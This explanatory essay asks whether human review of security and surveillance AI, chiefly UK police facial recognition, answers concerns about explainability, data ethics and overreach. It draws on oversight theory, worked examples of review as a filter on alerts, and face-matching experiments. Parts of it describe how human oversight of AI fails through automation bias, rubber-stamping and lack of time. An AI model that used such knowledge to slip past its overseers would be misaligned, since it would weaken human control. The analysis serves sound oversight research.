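# Human oversight of security and surveillance AI: does it answer concerns about explainability and overreach?

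## What human reviewers are asked to do in security and surveillance AI

Security and surveillance AI is software that searches, scans or ranks information about people, objects and events so that an authority can decide where to look next. Police forces use it to identify faces in CCTV footage, and airports use it to scan X-ray images of bags. Companies use it to sort warnings from their computer networks, and intelligence agencies use it to process more imagery and text than their analysts could read. Organisations that use such tools commonly assure the public that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. In this arrangement, usually called human review or "human in the loop", the person can accept or reject the output.

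In its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, states that "Facial recognition technology is not automated decision making" and that officers and trained operators will always decide whether and how to use a suggested match. The statement appears under a question about fairness and bias, so the ministry plainly means it as an answer to critics. These critics object that nobody can explain the output, that the data and error rates are unfair or unlawful, and that the surveillance reaches too far.

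Whether human review answers concerns about explainability and overreach depends on what the reviewer does. In substantive review, the reviewer has the information, skill, time and authority to reach a different result from the system's, and uses them. Nominal review is formally in place but rarely can or does correct a wrong output. A police force using either kind could truthfully say that a human makes the decision.

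### One facial recognition search, from image to arrest

Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event to compare a stored image of an unknown person with a database of known faces. The main UK database, the Police National Database, holds over 19 million custody photographs, about 16 million of them searchable by face, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025).

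An investigator first chooses a probe image, which is a still from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone. In most areas of Scotland a supervisor must approve the search, though the Commissioner found that Police Scotland keeps no record of refused requests. Officers therefore decide whether to search before there is any AI output to review.

The software then locates the face in the picture and converts it into a template, a set of numbers representing its features. It compares that template with those in the database and calculates a similarity score for each pair, as POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains in a 2026 briefing. The Commissioner mentions measurements such as the distance between the eyes. In systems built with machine learning, many of the numbers have no such everyday meaning.

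The system reports only possible matches that score at or above the match threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more possible matches, including more wrong ones, while raising it misses more of the right people. The Home Office's longer guide, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), leaves that balance to the police. For the national database, people far senior to the operator set the threshold. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of a 2026 inspection, describes how police raised the threshold after tests had shown more false matches for some demographic groups. The change also cut the number of successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again the same month, after feedback from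 police users.

The operator receives a candidate list of up to 50 faces, ranked by similarity to the probe image, then compares each face with that image and decides whether any is a match. Some results are easy to reject. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner gives the example of an older, bald white man for whom the software might return a young Black woman with a full head of hair, because the measurements happen to be close. It is harder to reject a stranger who really does look like the suspect, and a search through millions of faces is likely to find one.

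If the operator accepts a candidate, the result goes to an investigating officer, who compares the faces again and looks for corroboration, meaning evidence independent of the AI output that supports or contradicts it. This might be a phone record, a witness, or proof that the person was in another town. The government's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests on the search software says that the result is intelligence rather than evidence, and that it must be corroborated before any operational decision. Arrest is then a separate decision under the ordinary rules of investigation. Corroboration is the only step that brings in new information, since the operator and the investigator otherwise judge the same two pictures. But investigators can skip it, and HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in its November 2026 statement *Police forces and the National Crime Agency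 must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to do it.

### The reviewer's place in other systems

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist of people being sought. When a similarity score passes the threshold, nearby officers receive the camera image and the watchlist image. They decide whether the two match and whether to approach the person, but an arrest requires separate reasonable grounds. Officers have far less time than an operator at a desk because the person is walking away, but they can ask the person who they are. A third variant, which the Home Office calls operator-initiated facial recognition, lets an officer photograph someone with a phone app and check the face against a list. The same officer may take the photo, judge the result and act on it.

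In passenger screening, the software typically marks a suspicious region on an X-ray or body scan, and a screener clears the passenger or orders a search. A false alert means a few minutes' delay and some indignity for the passenger, while a missed weapon could lead to deaths, so the screener has good reason to search when in doubt. In cyber alert triage, the problem is the volume of warnings about possible intrusions. Software groups and ranks them, and an analyst closes each one or passes it on for investigation.

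In intelligence analysis, the reviewer enters even later in the process. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) describes systems that filter bulk data, then flag and prioritise items for an analyst. One example is a neural network that searched satellite images of some 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites. It matched human analysts' 90% accuracy and worked eighty times faster. An analyst can reject a site that such a system has flagged, but to find one it missed, the analyst would have to go back to the images and do the work the system was meant to save.

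### Before the action, during it, and above it

All of these are mainly human review before action, but oversight can also refer to other arrangements. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues distinguish this monitoring from human approval of an output in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of a 2025 research seminar. For example, a network defence tool may disconnect an infected computer on its own while an analyst watches and can reconnect it. The analyst can shorten the harm of a mistake but usually cannot prevent it.

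Human review may cover only part of a system. In live facial recognition, an officer reviews each alert before police stop anyone, but nobody reviews the scanning itself, which included 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, according to POST.

Supervision of the whole programme sits above both. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose at least three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct or halt single outputs. Systemic overseers study results in aggregate and can recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Applied to policing, this scheme puts the operator in the real-time layer and whoever compares error rates between ethnic groups or sets the threshold in the systemic layer. The distinction matters because some faults show up only across thousands of cases. An operator could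 work carefully for a year and never notice that the candidate lists contain more wrong faces for one group than for another.

### Three concerns and the question each puts to a reviewer

**Explainability** is how far a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. For a reviewer, this means asking why the system flagged a particular person and whether the reviewer can test that reason. The concern is about individual cases, which are what reviewers examine.

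**Data ethics** covers the fairness and lawfulness of the data and of the errors. The reviewer would have to ask whether the police should hold this photograph at all, and whether the system is wrong more often for people like this one. An operator cannot answer either question by comparing two faces on a screen. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that the national database contains hundreds of thousands of illegally retained images, years after a 2012 High Court ruling against the practice. The campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number in the millions. In December 2025, leads at the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members hold police forces in England and Wales to account, wrote that an "in-built bias" in some circumstances made the national search tool more likely to match Black and Asian people wrongly than white people.

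**Overreach** is surveillance of more people, for more purposes or with more data than law or proportionality allows. It concerns whether a search or deployment should happen, even if its outputs are accurate. *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, addresses the necessity and proportionality of a deployment alongside the risk of false matches. POST reports that police forces have run facial searches against the passport database, which holds images of over 45 million people. Even if every match were correct and every operator did the job perfectly, the objection that people provided those photographs to get a passport would be just as strong.

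The concerns can overlap, since an unlawfully kept custody photograph is bad data and also widens the group of people under surveillance, but they need separate answers. Blanchard and Taddeo likewise treat intrusion, explainability and bias as separate ethical problems in intelligence work.

### What a score or an explanation tells the reviewer

The similarity score measures how alike two face templates are, not the probability that they show the same person. The two are easy to confuse, especially for a reviewer who may want to know how sure the system is. Big Brother Watch, for example, refers to a "probability score" while criticising officers for trusting matches too much.

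The threshold of 0.6 that some live systems use does not mean that a match has a 60% chance of being correct. If it did, many alerts near the threshold would be wrong, but POST reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts (more than 99%) from the Metropolitan Police's live systems in 2024–25 were true.

That high figure does not belong to the score either, because it depends on who walks past the camera. The National Physical Laboratory, a UK testing body, found that the live system two forces use has an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of falsely flagging a passer-by when the list holds 10,000 images. With *w* wanted people and *n* others in the crowd, the share of alerts that are correct is then

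0.89*w* / (0.89*w* + *n*/6,000).

Take 60,000 ordinary passers-by, who would set off about ten false alerts. If 100 wanted people are also in the crowd, there are 89 true alerts and about 90% of all alerts are correct. If only two wanted people are there, the figure falls to about 15%. The software and the threshold have not changed. (The Home Office says that real false alert rates have been far better than the worst case, which would raise both percentages.)

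Retrospective searches can mislead operators in a similar way. The same laboratory found that the national database search returns the right person in over 99% of cases if that person is in the database. Police Scotland made 3,813 such searches in 2023–24 and got only 57 leads, which is consistent with that finding because many suspects may never have had a custody photograph taken, or only one too poor to search. But an operator who forgets that the 99% figure applies only to people in the database will expect the right face to be on the list, and will be inclined to pick one.

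Explanations are meant to give the reviewer more than a number. One common form highlights the regions of an image that most affected the output. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that marks suspect areas on a brain scan for a radiologist, and baggage screening works in much the same way. Another form lists weighted factors. For example, a cyber alert's rank might come mostly from a login from a new country and slightly from the hour of night. A system can also show comparable cases, such as earlier alerts with a similar pattern and what investigators found.

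Each form of explanation gives the reviewer something different to check. A screener can look for a blade inside the marked region. An analyst can call the employee and ask about the new country. The usefulness of comparable cases depends on how well their outcomes were recorded. The benefit is less clear for faces, because a highlighted nose shows the operator which part of the picture influenced the score but not whether two different people have similar noses.

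### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. A facial search operator needs a usable probe image and an understanding of what the software gets wrong. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that guidance for Police Scotland's users did not cover the technology's limits or automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues think explanations might help. They also describe a technique that returns a set of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one. Police facial search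 also returns a set of possible answers, the candidate list, but without that guarantee.

*Causal power* is the ability to change the outcome. An officer has it if they can compare the two images after a live alert and let the person walk on. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is broken or an action that others in the workplace routinely ignore. A security analyst has only a pseudo-option if they can mark an alert as false in a note, but nobody reads it and the employee stays locked out of the network.

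*Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. The paper's example is supervising self-driving vehicles, which can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A baggage screener who has watched several hundred harmless suitcases go by is in much the same position.

*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. An operator whose manager counts identifications may have all the necessary skills and powers and still approve weak matches. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops and theories of work design, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that more motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

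The conditions are a conceptual proposal. They help locate a failure, but words such as "sufficient" and "suitable" leave open how much knowledge or time is enough. They also affect who can be blamed. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible, so a reviewer who lacks one of them may not be responsible for the error, regardless of what is written in the procedure manual. Gaube and colleagues warn of badly designed oversight that leaves people responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so. The same person can also meet the conditions for one risk but not another. An operator who can reject a wrong face match has causal power over a misidentification, but not over which photographs the police keep.

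## What theory says review can and cannot correct

An operator who can reject a face match filters the system's alerts before they reach the police. How much this helps depends on how well the operator tells true alerts from false ones.

A camera scans 1,000,000 faces, 50 of which belong to people on the watchlist. The system flags 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, which produces about 100 false alerts, so about 31% of the 145 alerts are correct. A reviewer then rejects 80% of the false alerts and 20% of the true ones. That leaves 36 true alerts and 20 false ones, so 64% of the alerts that reach officers on the street are correct.

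Eighty people have avoided a mistaken stop, but the reviewer has also let nine wanted people go, on top of the five the system missed. Even the most careful reviewer could not have caught those five, because they never set off an alert.

The general rule is that

odds after review = odds before review × (share of true alerts accepted / share of false alerts accepted),

where the odds are the number of true alerts for each false one. In the example, 45/100 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.8, which is the same as 36 to 20. The reviewer's contribution is the second fraction, here equal to four. For someone who approves everything it equals one, and review changes nothing. It also equals one for someone who rejects alerts at random.

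| Reviewer | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Rejects 80% of false and 20% of true alerts | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| Rejects 60% of all alerts at random | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| Rejects 40% of false and 20% of true alerts | 36 | 60 | 37.5% |

The competent reviewer rejects 89 of the 145 alerts, an override rate of 61%. The random reviewer has almost the same rate, so a high override rate does not show that review works. A rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, treats an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as not reviewing.

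Human review can catch many errors and still leave a lot if the system it checks is wrong often enough. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of benefit fraud without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. If the two sets of cases were otherwise alike, which they may not have been, review raised the odds that an accusation was correct about seventeenfold.

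### Errors that the reviewer and the system share

The 80% in the example assumes that false alerts are fairly easy to recognise. But the 100 strangers the system picks are the people, out of nearly a million, whose templates are most like a template on the watchlist. If they are real look-alikes, the reviewer might reject only 40% of them. Sixty false alerts then remain beside the 36 true ones, so 37.5% of the remaining alerts are correct, which is not much better than with no review.

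Multiplying the system's error rate by the reviewer's gives their combined error rate only if the reviewer was tested on faces that fooled the software. Suppose the system wrongly flags 1 passer-by in 10,000, and the reviewer wrongly accepts one in five mismatched faces in a test using random pairs. Multiplying these rates gives 1 error in 50,000. But if the reviewer accepts 60% of the faces that fooled the software, the combined rate is about 1 in 17,000. A police force that tested its operators on random pairs would therefore expect them to catch far more false alerts than they actually would.

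Resemblance is only one source of shared error. A blurred CCTV still hides the same details from the software and the operator. Automation bias is another source, and experiments on face matching have measured how often reviewers go wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This would be easy to arrange for a baggage X-ray but harder for a live face alert, because an officer who receives an alert already knows that the software found a match. Mixing in some pairs that scored below the threshold would make the software's result less obvious, but the officer would have more pairs to check.

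Reviewers correct errors better with new evidence than with a second look at the same material. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent writing code. They missed hidden defects but were confident, because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed a fault. A reviewer who compares the same two photographs again is running a generic check of this kind, rather than seeking corroboration that could expose an error.

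The relative skill of the person and the software matters too. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the "loop" metaphor, cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies of decision systems. The survey found that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although they brought gains where the AI did not outperform people. The studies covered many kinds of decisions, so the result is weak evidence about any particular police system. But it is evidence against the assumption that adding a person to a good system must improve it.

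### When false alerts become rare

Suppose the developer improves the software until it wrongly flags only one passer-by in a million. There are now 46 alerts, one of them false. A reviewer with the same skill as before would let nine wanted people go for an 80% chance of sparing one innocent person. Few police commanders would accept that. The sensible policy is to approve nearly every alert, which leaves the one wrongly flagged person with little protection.

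Some real systems are already close to this. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of ten false alerts in 2,077, an officer who had handled 100 alerts would have only about a 38% chance of having seen a false one.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, including the job of checking that the automation works. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task", since the computer is used because it decides faster and takes more into account than the person checking it.

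Limited attention is part of the difficulty. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also monitor a machine poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise tick a box marked "I have compared both images" without properly comparing them.

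She also argues that automation weakens the skills it relies on. Skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a process works only through practice with feedback on the results. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

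Not all of this applies to security work. The half-hour limit applies most directly to a human on the loop, who may be watching a quiet screen. It applies less to a reviewer of alerts, who has to respond to each one. The argument about skill is more relevant. When software closes the easy cyber alerts, junior analysts lose the cases they would have learned from but still receive the harder ones. Feedback may also be poor. An operator who forwards a face match and never hears whether it was right learns little from the practice.

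As a remedy, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes planting known faults among the real cases and measuring how many the reviewer catches. Bainbridge, however, warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. The two positions are compatible if reviewers know that tests occur and learn immediately afterwards which alerts were tests. Planted faults would then also supply some of the missing feedback, but only on the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

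### How much time each alert gets

If a security team has 20 analysts, each with seven hours a day to review alerts, and the software raises 10,000 alerts a day, each alert gets about 50 seconds. If the number of alerts rises tenfold and the team stays the same size, each gets about five seconds.

Fifty seconds is an average, and a good team would spend more time on some alerts than on others. It could close 9,500 obvious alerts in 20 seconds each and still have more than ten minutes for each of the other 500. An average of five seconds leaves almost no time to redistribute. To get back to 50 seconds, the organisation would need 200 analysts, or it could let the software close most alerts without human review. The second option is much cheaper, but people would then review only the alerts the software had ranked highest.

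*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that approving each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. The alternatives have weaknesses too. Monitoring by exception depends on vigilance, which fades, and people who review only aggregate results are late to notice harm to an individual. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes the stricter position that if a decision must be made faster than a competent reviewer can make it, the system should act by itself within fixed limits instead of waiting for human approval. This seems reasonable for a tool that disconnects infected computers, because an analyst can reconnect them. For arrests, the same reasoning suggests reducing alerts or adding staff so that reviewers have enough time.

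A system's accuracy is also a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's outputs and 29.6% of the other's. At 10,000 outputs a day, the difference is 960 reviews.

Time is a particular problem when police use general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that summarises a case file. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, accepts that review can work for narrow tools. The reviewer of a face-matching system only has to check whether its output makes sense in a wider context, not how the system works. With a case summary, the software has done the analysis that would have given the reviewer that context. To find out what the summary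 left out, the reviewer has to read the file, which takes the time the tool was supposed to save. The paper calls it incoherent to promise both full productivity gains and full human judgement. That may be too strong, since a reviewer could check a sample of files closely, though this would protect only the people whose files were sampled.

### What a perfect reviewer leaves unchanged

If a perfect reviewer checked the camera's alerts in the first example, rejecting all 100 false ones and accepting all 45 true ones, the police would stop nobody by mistake. The camera would still have scanned a million faces, nearly all belonging to people nobody was looking for.

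Suppose next that the police force, which had listed only people wanted for violent offences, adds everyone with an unpaid fine. Ten times as many people in the crowd are now on the watchlist. The perfect reviewer passes about 450 alerts, and every one of them is correct. The accuracy record looks just as good as before, although the system now serves a different purpose and leads to ten times as many stops. The reviewer decides whether an alert is right, but other people have already decided who goes on the list, what the list is for and where its photographs come from. (Review even adds a small intrusion of its own, because an officer has to look at the face of each innocent person whom the system flags.)

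Ordinary review similarly fails to detect when errors fall unequally on different groups. If 70 of the 100 false alerts fall on one ethnic group and 30 on another of the same size, a reviewer who rejects 80% of each leaves 14 and 6. Fewer people suffer, but a member of the first group is still more than twice as likely to be the victim of an error. To equalise the numbers, the reviewer would have to reject 91% of the first group's false alerts, but couldn't learn this from a single pair of photographs.

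Crootof and colleagues note that a human in the loop could reduce the speed and capacity of police surveillance, which they call a friction role. Review does limit the actions that follow an alert, because a force with few reviewers can follow up only so many alerts. It does not reduce the scanning or the collection of photographs, and a manager can remove the friction by giving each reviewer less time. A supervisor who refuses to authorise a search does limit the scope of surveillance, but is not reviewing an output.

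Gaube and colleagues reach a compatible position from safety theory. They treat human oversight as one layer of risk management because it cannot address every risk. Problems arise when an organisation presents oversight as sufficient on its own.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), University of Michigan professor Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies nevertheless legitimise faulty and controversial systems, giving agencies and the public a false sense of security. Green adds that even idealised review would not stop an algorithm from expanding surveillance.

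The second flaw does not depend entirely on the first. Even a reviewer who caught every wrong match would make a very large watchlist easier to defend, because its critics could no longer point to mistaken arrests. The Home Office answered a question about fairness by saying that officers always make the decision, which shows how easily an assurance about review can be given in place of an answer about something else. It is harder to show that such assurances cause governments to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, since a ministry that wants facial recognition may well buy it anyway.

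Green's argument also doesn't justify removing the reviewer from a system already in use. In the first example, removing the reviewer would raise the number of false alerts reaching officers from 20 to 100. Green objects to policies that rely on review without evidence that it works, and he would require agencies to justify both the algorithm and the proposed oversight before adopting either.

### Who takes the blame

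Green also argues that oversight policies shift responsibility from the leaders who adopt a system to the staff who operate it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names the operator's position after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

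Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and water was draining from the system, but operators thought there was too much water and shut off emergency cooling pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error.

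Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed over to the pilots, two of whom had mostly monitored aircraft of this kind rather than flown them by hand. The pilots made the wrong correction. Under its certification, the autopilot counted as working properly as long as it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so the failure could be attributed only to the crew.

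Similarly, a facial recognition tool meets its specification if it returns faces that resemble the suspect's, with a warning to check them. By that standard, the arrest of a lookalike never counts as a fault in the tool, and the blame falls on the operator whose name is on the form.

Elish does not claim that the human operator always takes the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. Courts and newspapers did not blame the technicians, partly because the fault emerged slowly and investigators had traced it to the software before the story became public. A reviewer of face matches is easier to blame than those technicians, because the reviewer has seen both photographs and approved the match. However, Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents and the press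 coverage of them, mainly in America, and she leaves legal liability aside. It shows how blame can shift to operators, but not how often it does in police work.

*Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes moving liability from the human in the loop to the people outside it whose choices determine whether an AI product is safe. This would give developers and buyers a reason to care about the quality of review. A reviewer who had enough time and information and still approved an obviously wrong match would remain liable, and should under the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out.

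### Giving the reviewer a defined role

Crootof and colleagues think the usual mistake comes earlier, when policymakers add a person without deciding what the person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together can combine human slowness with the machine's inability to handle an unusual case just as easily as they can combine the strengths of both, which is the result the lists suggest.

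The article identifies nine roles that a human might have. The obvious one is correcting errors. Others include keeping a service running when the software fails, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected, and being answerable for the result. Some are less admirable, such as showing that somebody has done something. The roles can conflict. For example, a manager who wants more correct matches per hour will think a reviewer is failing if the reviewer's role is to slow the system down.

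Human review only partly answers the concern about explainability. An officer can explain why two photographs seem to show the same man, but usually cannot explain why the software chose that man from millions. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human explanation given without understanding how the algorithm reached its result is little more than a rationalisation after the fact.

Their example is police facial recognition. If the reviewer's role is to prevent false arrests, they suggest minimum accuracy standards for the software, training, job security for reviewers who speak up, and a way for reviewers to see how the system performs over time. They say a human in the loop would "probably not" address the power that such surveillance gives the police.

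Naming the reviewer's role makes failure easier to detect because people then know what to measure. It does not provide the money or time for review, and the three professors concede that successfully putting a human in the loop may not be worth the effort. Some roles, such as protecting dignity, are also much harder to test than error correction.

### What accuracy figures leave out

Defenders of human review can reply that the filter arithmetic is too narrow because it counts every rejected true alert as a mistake. An officer may see that a match is correct and still decide not to stop the person, for example a woman who missed a court date but is taking a sick child to hospital. Crootof and colleagues call this situational correction, where a reviewer overrides an output that is right in general but wrong for the circumstances. A rule written in advance cannot cover every such case. Green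 also sets out this argument for discretion before criticising the policies that depend on it.

The same reply applies to accountability. A court can ask an officer why they made an arrest, and the person arrested can challenge the answer. Some people go further and believe a human decision is inherently more respectful. Crootof and colleagues prefer the weaker claim that human involvement matters because a person can listen, consider the individual's circumstances and let that individual contest the decision.

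Discretion is a good reason to keep people in decisions about arrest even where software is more accurate than they are. But it also demands more of review, because nobody can weigh a stranger's circumstances in five seconds, and an officer who must explain to a superior every decision not to arrest will make that decision less often. Discretion can also be unfair. Research cited by Crootof and colleagues found that people follow or depart from algorithmic advice in biased ways. A police force that claims discretion as a benefit would need to record why its officers let correctly matched people go, because otherwise its figures would not show whether an officer chose to be lenient or misread the photograph.

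## Experiments on people checking facial recognition matches

Almost anyone can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger is much harder. The average person gets 10–30% of such pairs wrong in standard tests, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024).

### Choosing from a candidate list

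White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the output of a real search system. They took photographs from Australian passport applications and, for each one, had commercial software search more than a million other passport images for similar faces. Participants saw the applicant's photograph above eight similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers had replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to say whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, which face it was.

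Thirty-six students got 45.1% of the lists right for adult applicants, whose two photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average. They did worse with adolescents (41.1%) and children (39.0%). Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraudulent applications.

The researchers then tested passport staff, allowing 18 seconds per list. The 24 officers who used this software at work, checking about 60 lists a day, got 48.1% right. A comparison group of 48 untrained people got 47.6%. The officers had worked for the passport office for eight years on average, but long-serving officers were no more accurate than new ones.

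Seven specialist examiners, who analyse faces in suspected fraud cases, did much better but still got only 69.1% of the lists right. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else but chose a wrong face less often. Avoiding wrong choices is the more valuable skill in a police search, because a wrong choice points to an innocent person. Seven examiners were too few to show whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability made the difference.

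White and colleagues blame part of the difficulty on the search, which picks out the closest lookalikes from a huge database. In an earlier experiment, people had a 30% error rate on arrays of ten faces that researchers had assembled by hand from photographs taken on the same day. A larger database is more likely to contain the right person, but it also gives the reviewer more convincing wrong answers. Longer lists may add to the problem, and a search of the UK's national database can return 50 candidates. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, cite a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues in which novices and professional reviewers both made more errors as the number of candidates grew.

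The software in the passport study is more than ten years old. Newer systems are better at putting the right face on the list, but they do not make it easier for a person to tell that face from the others.

### The effect of a displayed answer

People in the passport study knew that software had chosen the faces, but the software did not tell them which one to pick. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) studied the effect of showing a verdict beside the photographs. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, excluding those who failed a check using celebrity faces. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person.

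A control group saw only the faces. The other participants also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. The researchers had set the labels to be right half the time.

Volunteers wrongly accepted 25% of the mismatched pairs when the label said "same person" and 17% when it said "different people". They also recognised more of the true matches when the label said "same person" (72%) than when it said "different people" (66%). These differences roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about 74% with either label.

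A label could have this effect by distracting people, making them worse at telling faces apart. Psychologists call this ability sensitivity and measure it with *d′*, where zero means guessing. The label could instead change how much resemblance people require before they answer "same". Howard and colleagues found no clear change in sensitivity, but the required resemblance did change. For answers near the middle of the scale, the shift was as large as a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. Labels from a computer and from a human had the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than computers'.

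People who review police alerts only see pairs that the software has already called possible matches, so the label always encourages them to accept. Accepting 72% of true matches and 25% of false ones multiplies the odds that an accepted match is correct by 2.9. The control group accepted 70% and 19%, which multiplied the odds by 3.7. The study did not test this comparison, and some of the gap may be chance, but a reviewer who requires less resemblance will usually let through proportionally more false matches.

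Labels influence people more when the faces are harder to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 150 people and, for some participants, digitally added a mask to one face in each pair. Among people who saw labels, masks reduced accuracy from about 80% to between 63% and 70%. With masks, people wrongly accepted 13% of mismatched pairs labelled "different people" and 33% of those labelled "same person". Masks also increased the labels' effect on how much resemblance people required to accept a pair, from 0.21 to 0.45 on the same scale as *d′*.

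People who saw a masked face were also just as confident as people who saw the whole face. A reviewer may therefore rely on the software most when they are least able to check it, without noticing that they are doing so. A blurred CCTV image might have the same effect, although the study did not test one.

In a second experiment with 497 people, the researchers told those who saw masked faces that the algorithm was right either 65% or 95% of the time. The shift was 0.16 and 0.25 respectively, but only 0.16 differed reliably from the earlier 0.45. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 70%. Being told how often the algorithm was right seems to have made people rely less on the label, but it didn't make them better at recognising faces.

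### People with advice against the system alone

Howard's labels were no more accurate than chance, whereas police and border agencies buy systems that are usually right. Carragher and Hancock ran five online experiments in the UK with more realistic advice. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84. In the second round, the advice groups also saw a computer's answer on the screen. Each advice group had 38 to 53 people.

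The answers came from a real algorithm that had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing some of its answers. In most of the experiments, they reversed the answers the algorithm had come closest to getting wrong.

| Type of advice | System alone | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" or "different" | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| The same, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
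| Accuracy stated beforehand | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Errors only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Poor system, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Good advice helped people in every experiment, but they never did as well as the system that gave it. In the first experiment, the system got two of 84 pairs wrong. People who saw its answers got about 14 wrong on average, even though the researchers had told them exactly how accurate it was. They followed some of its mistakes and rejected many of its correct answers. When the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs was on average 15 percentage points lower than when people worked without it.

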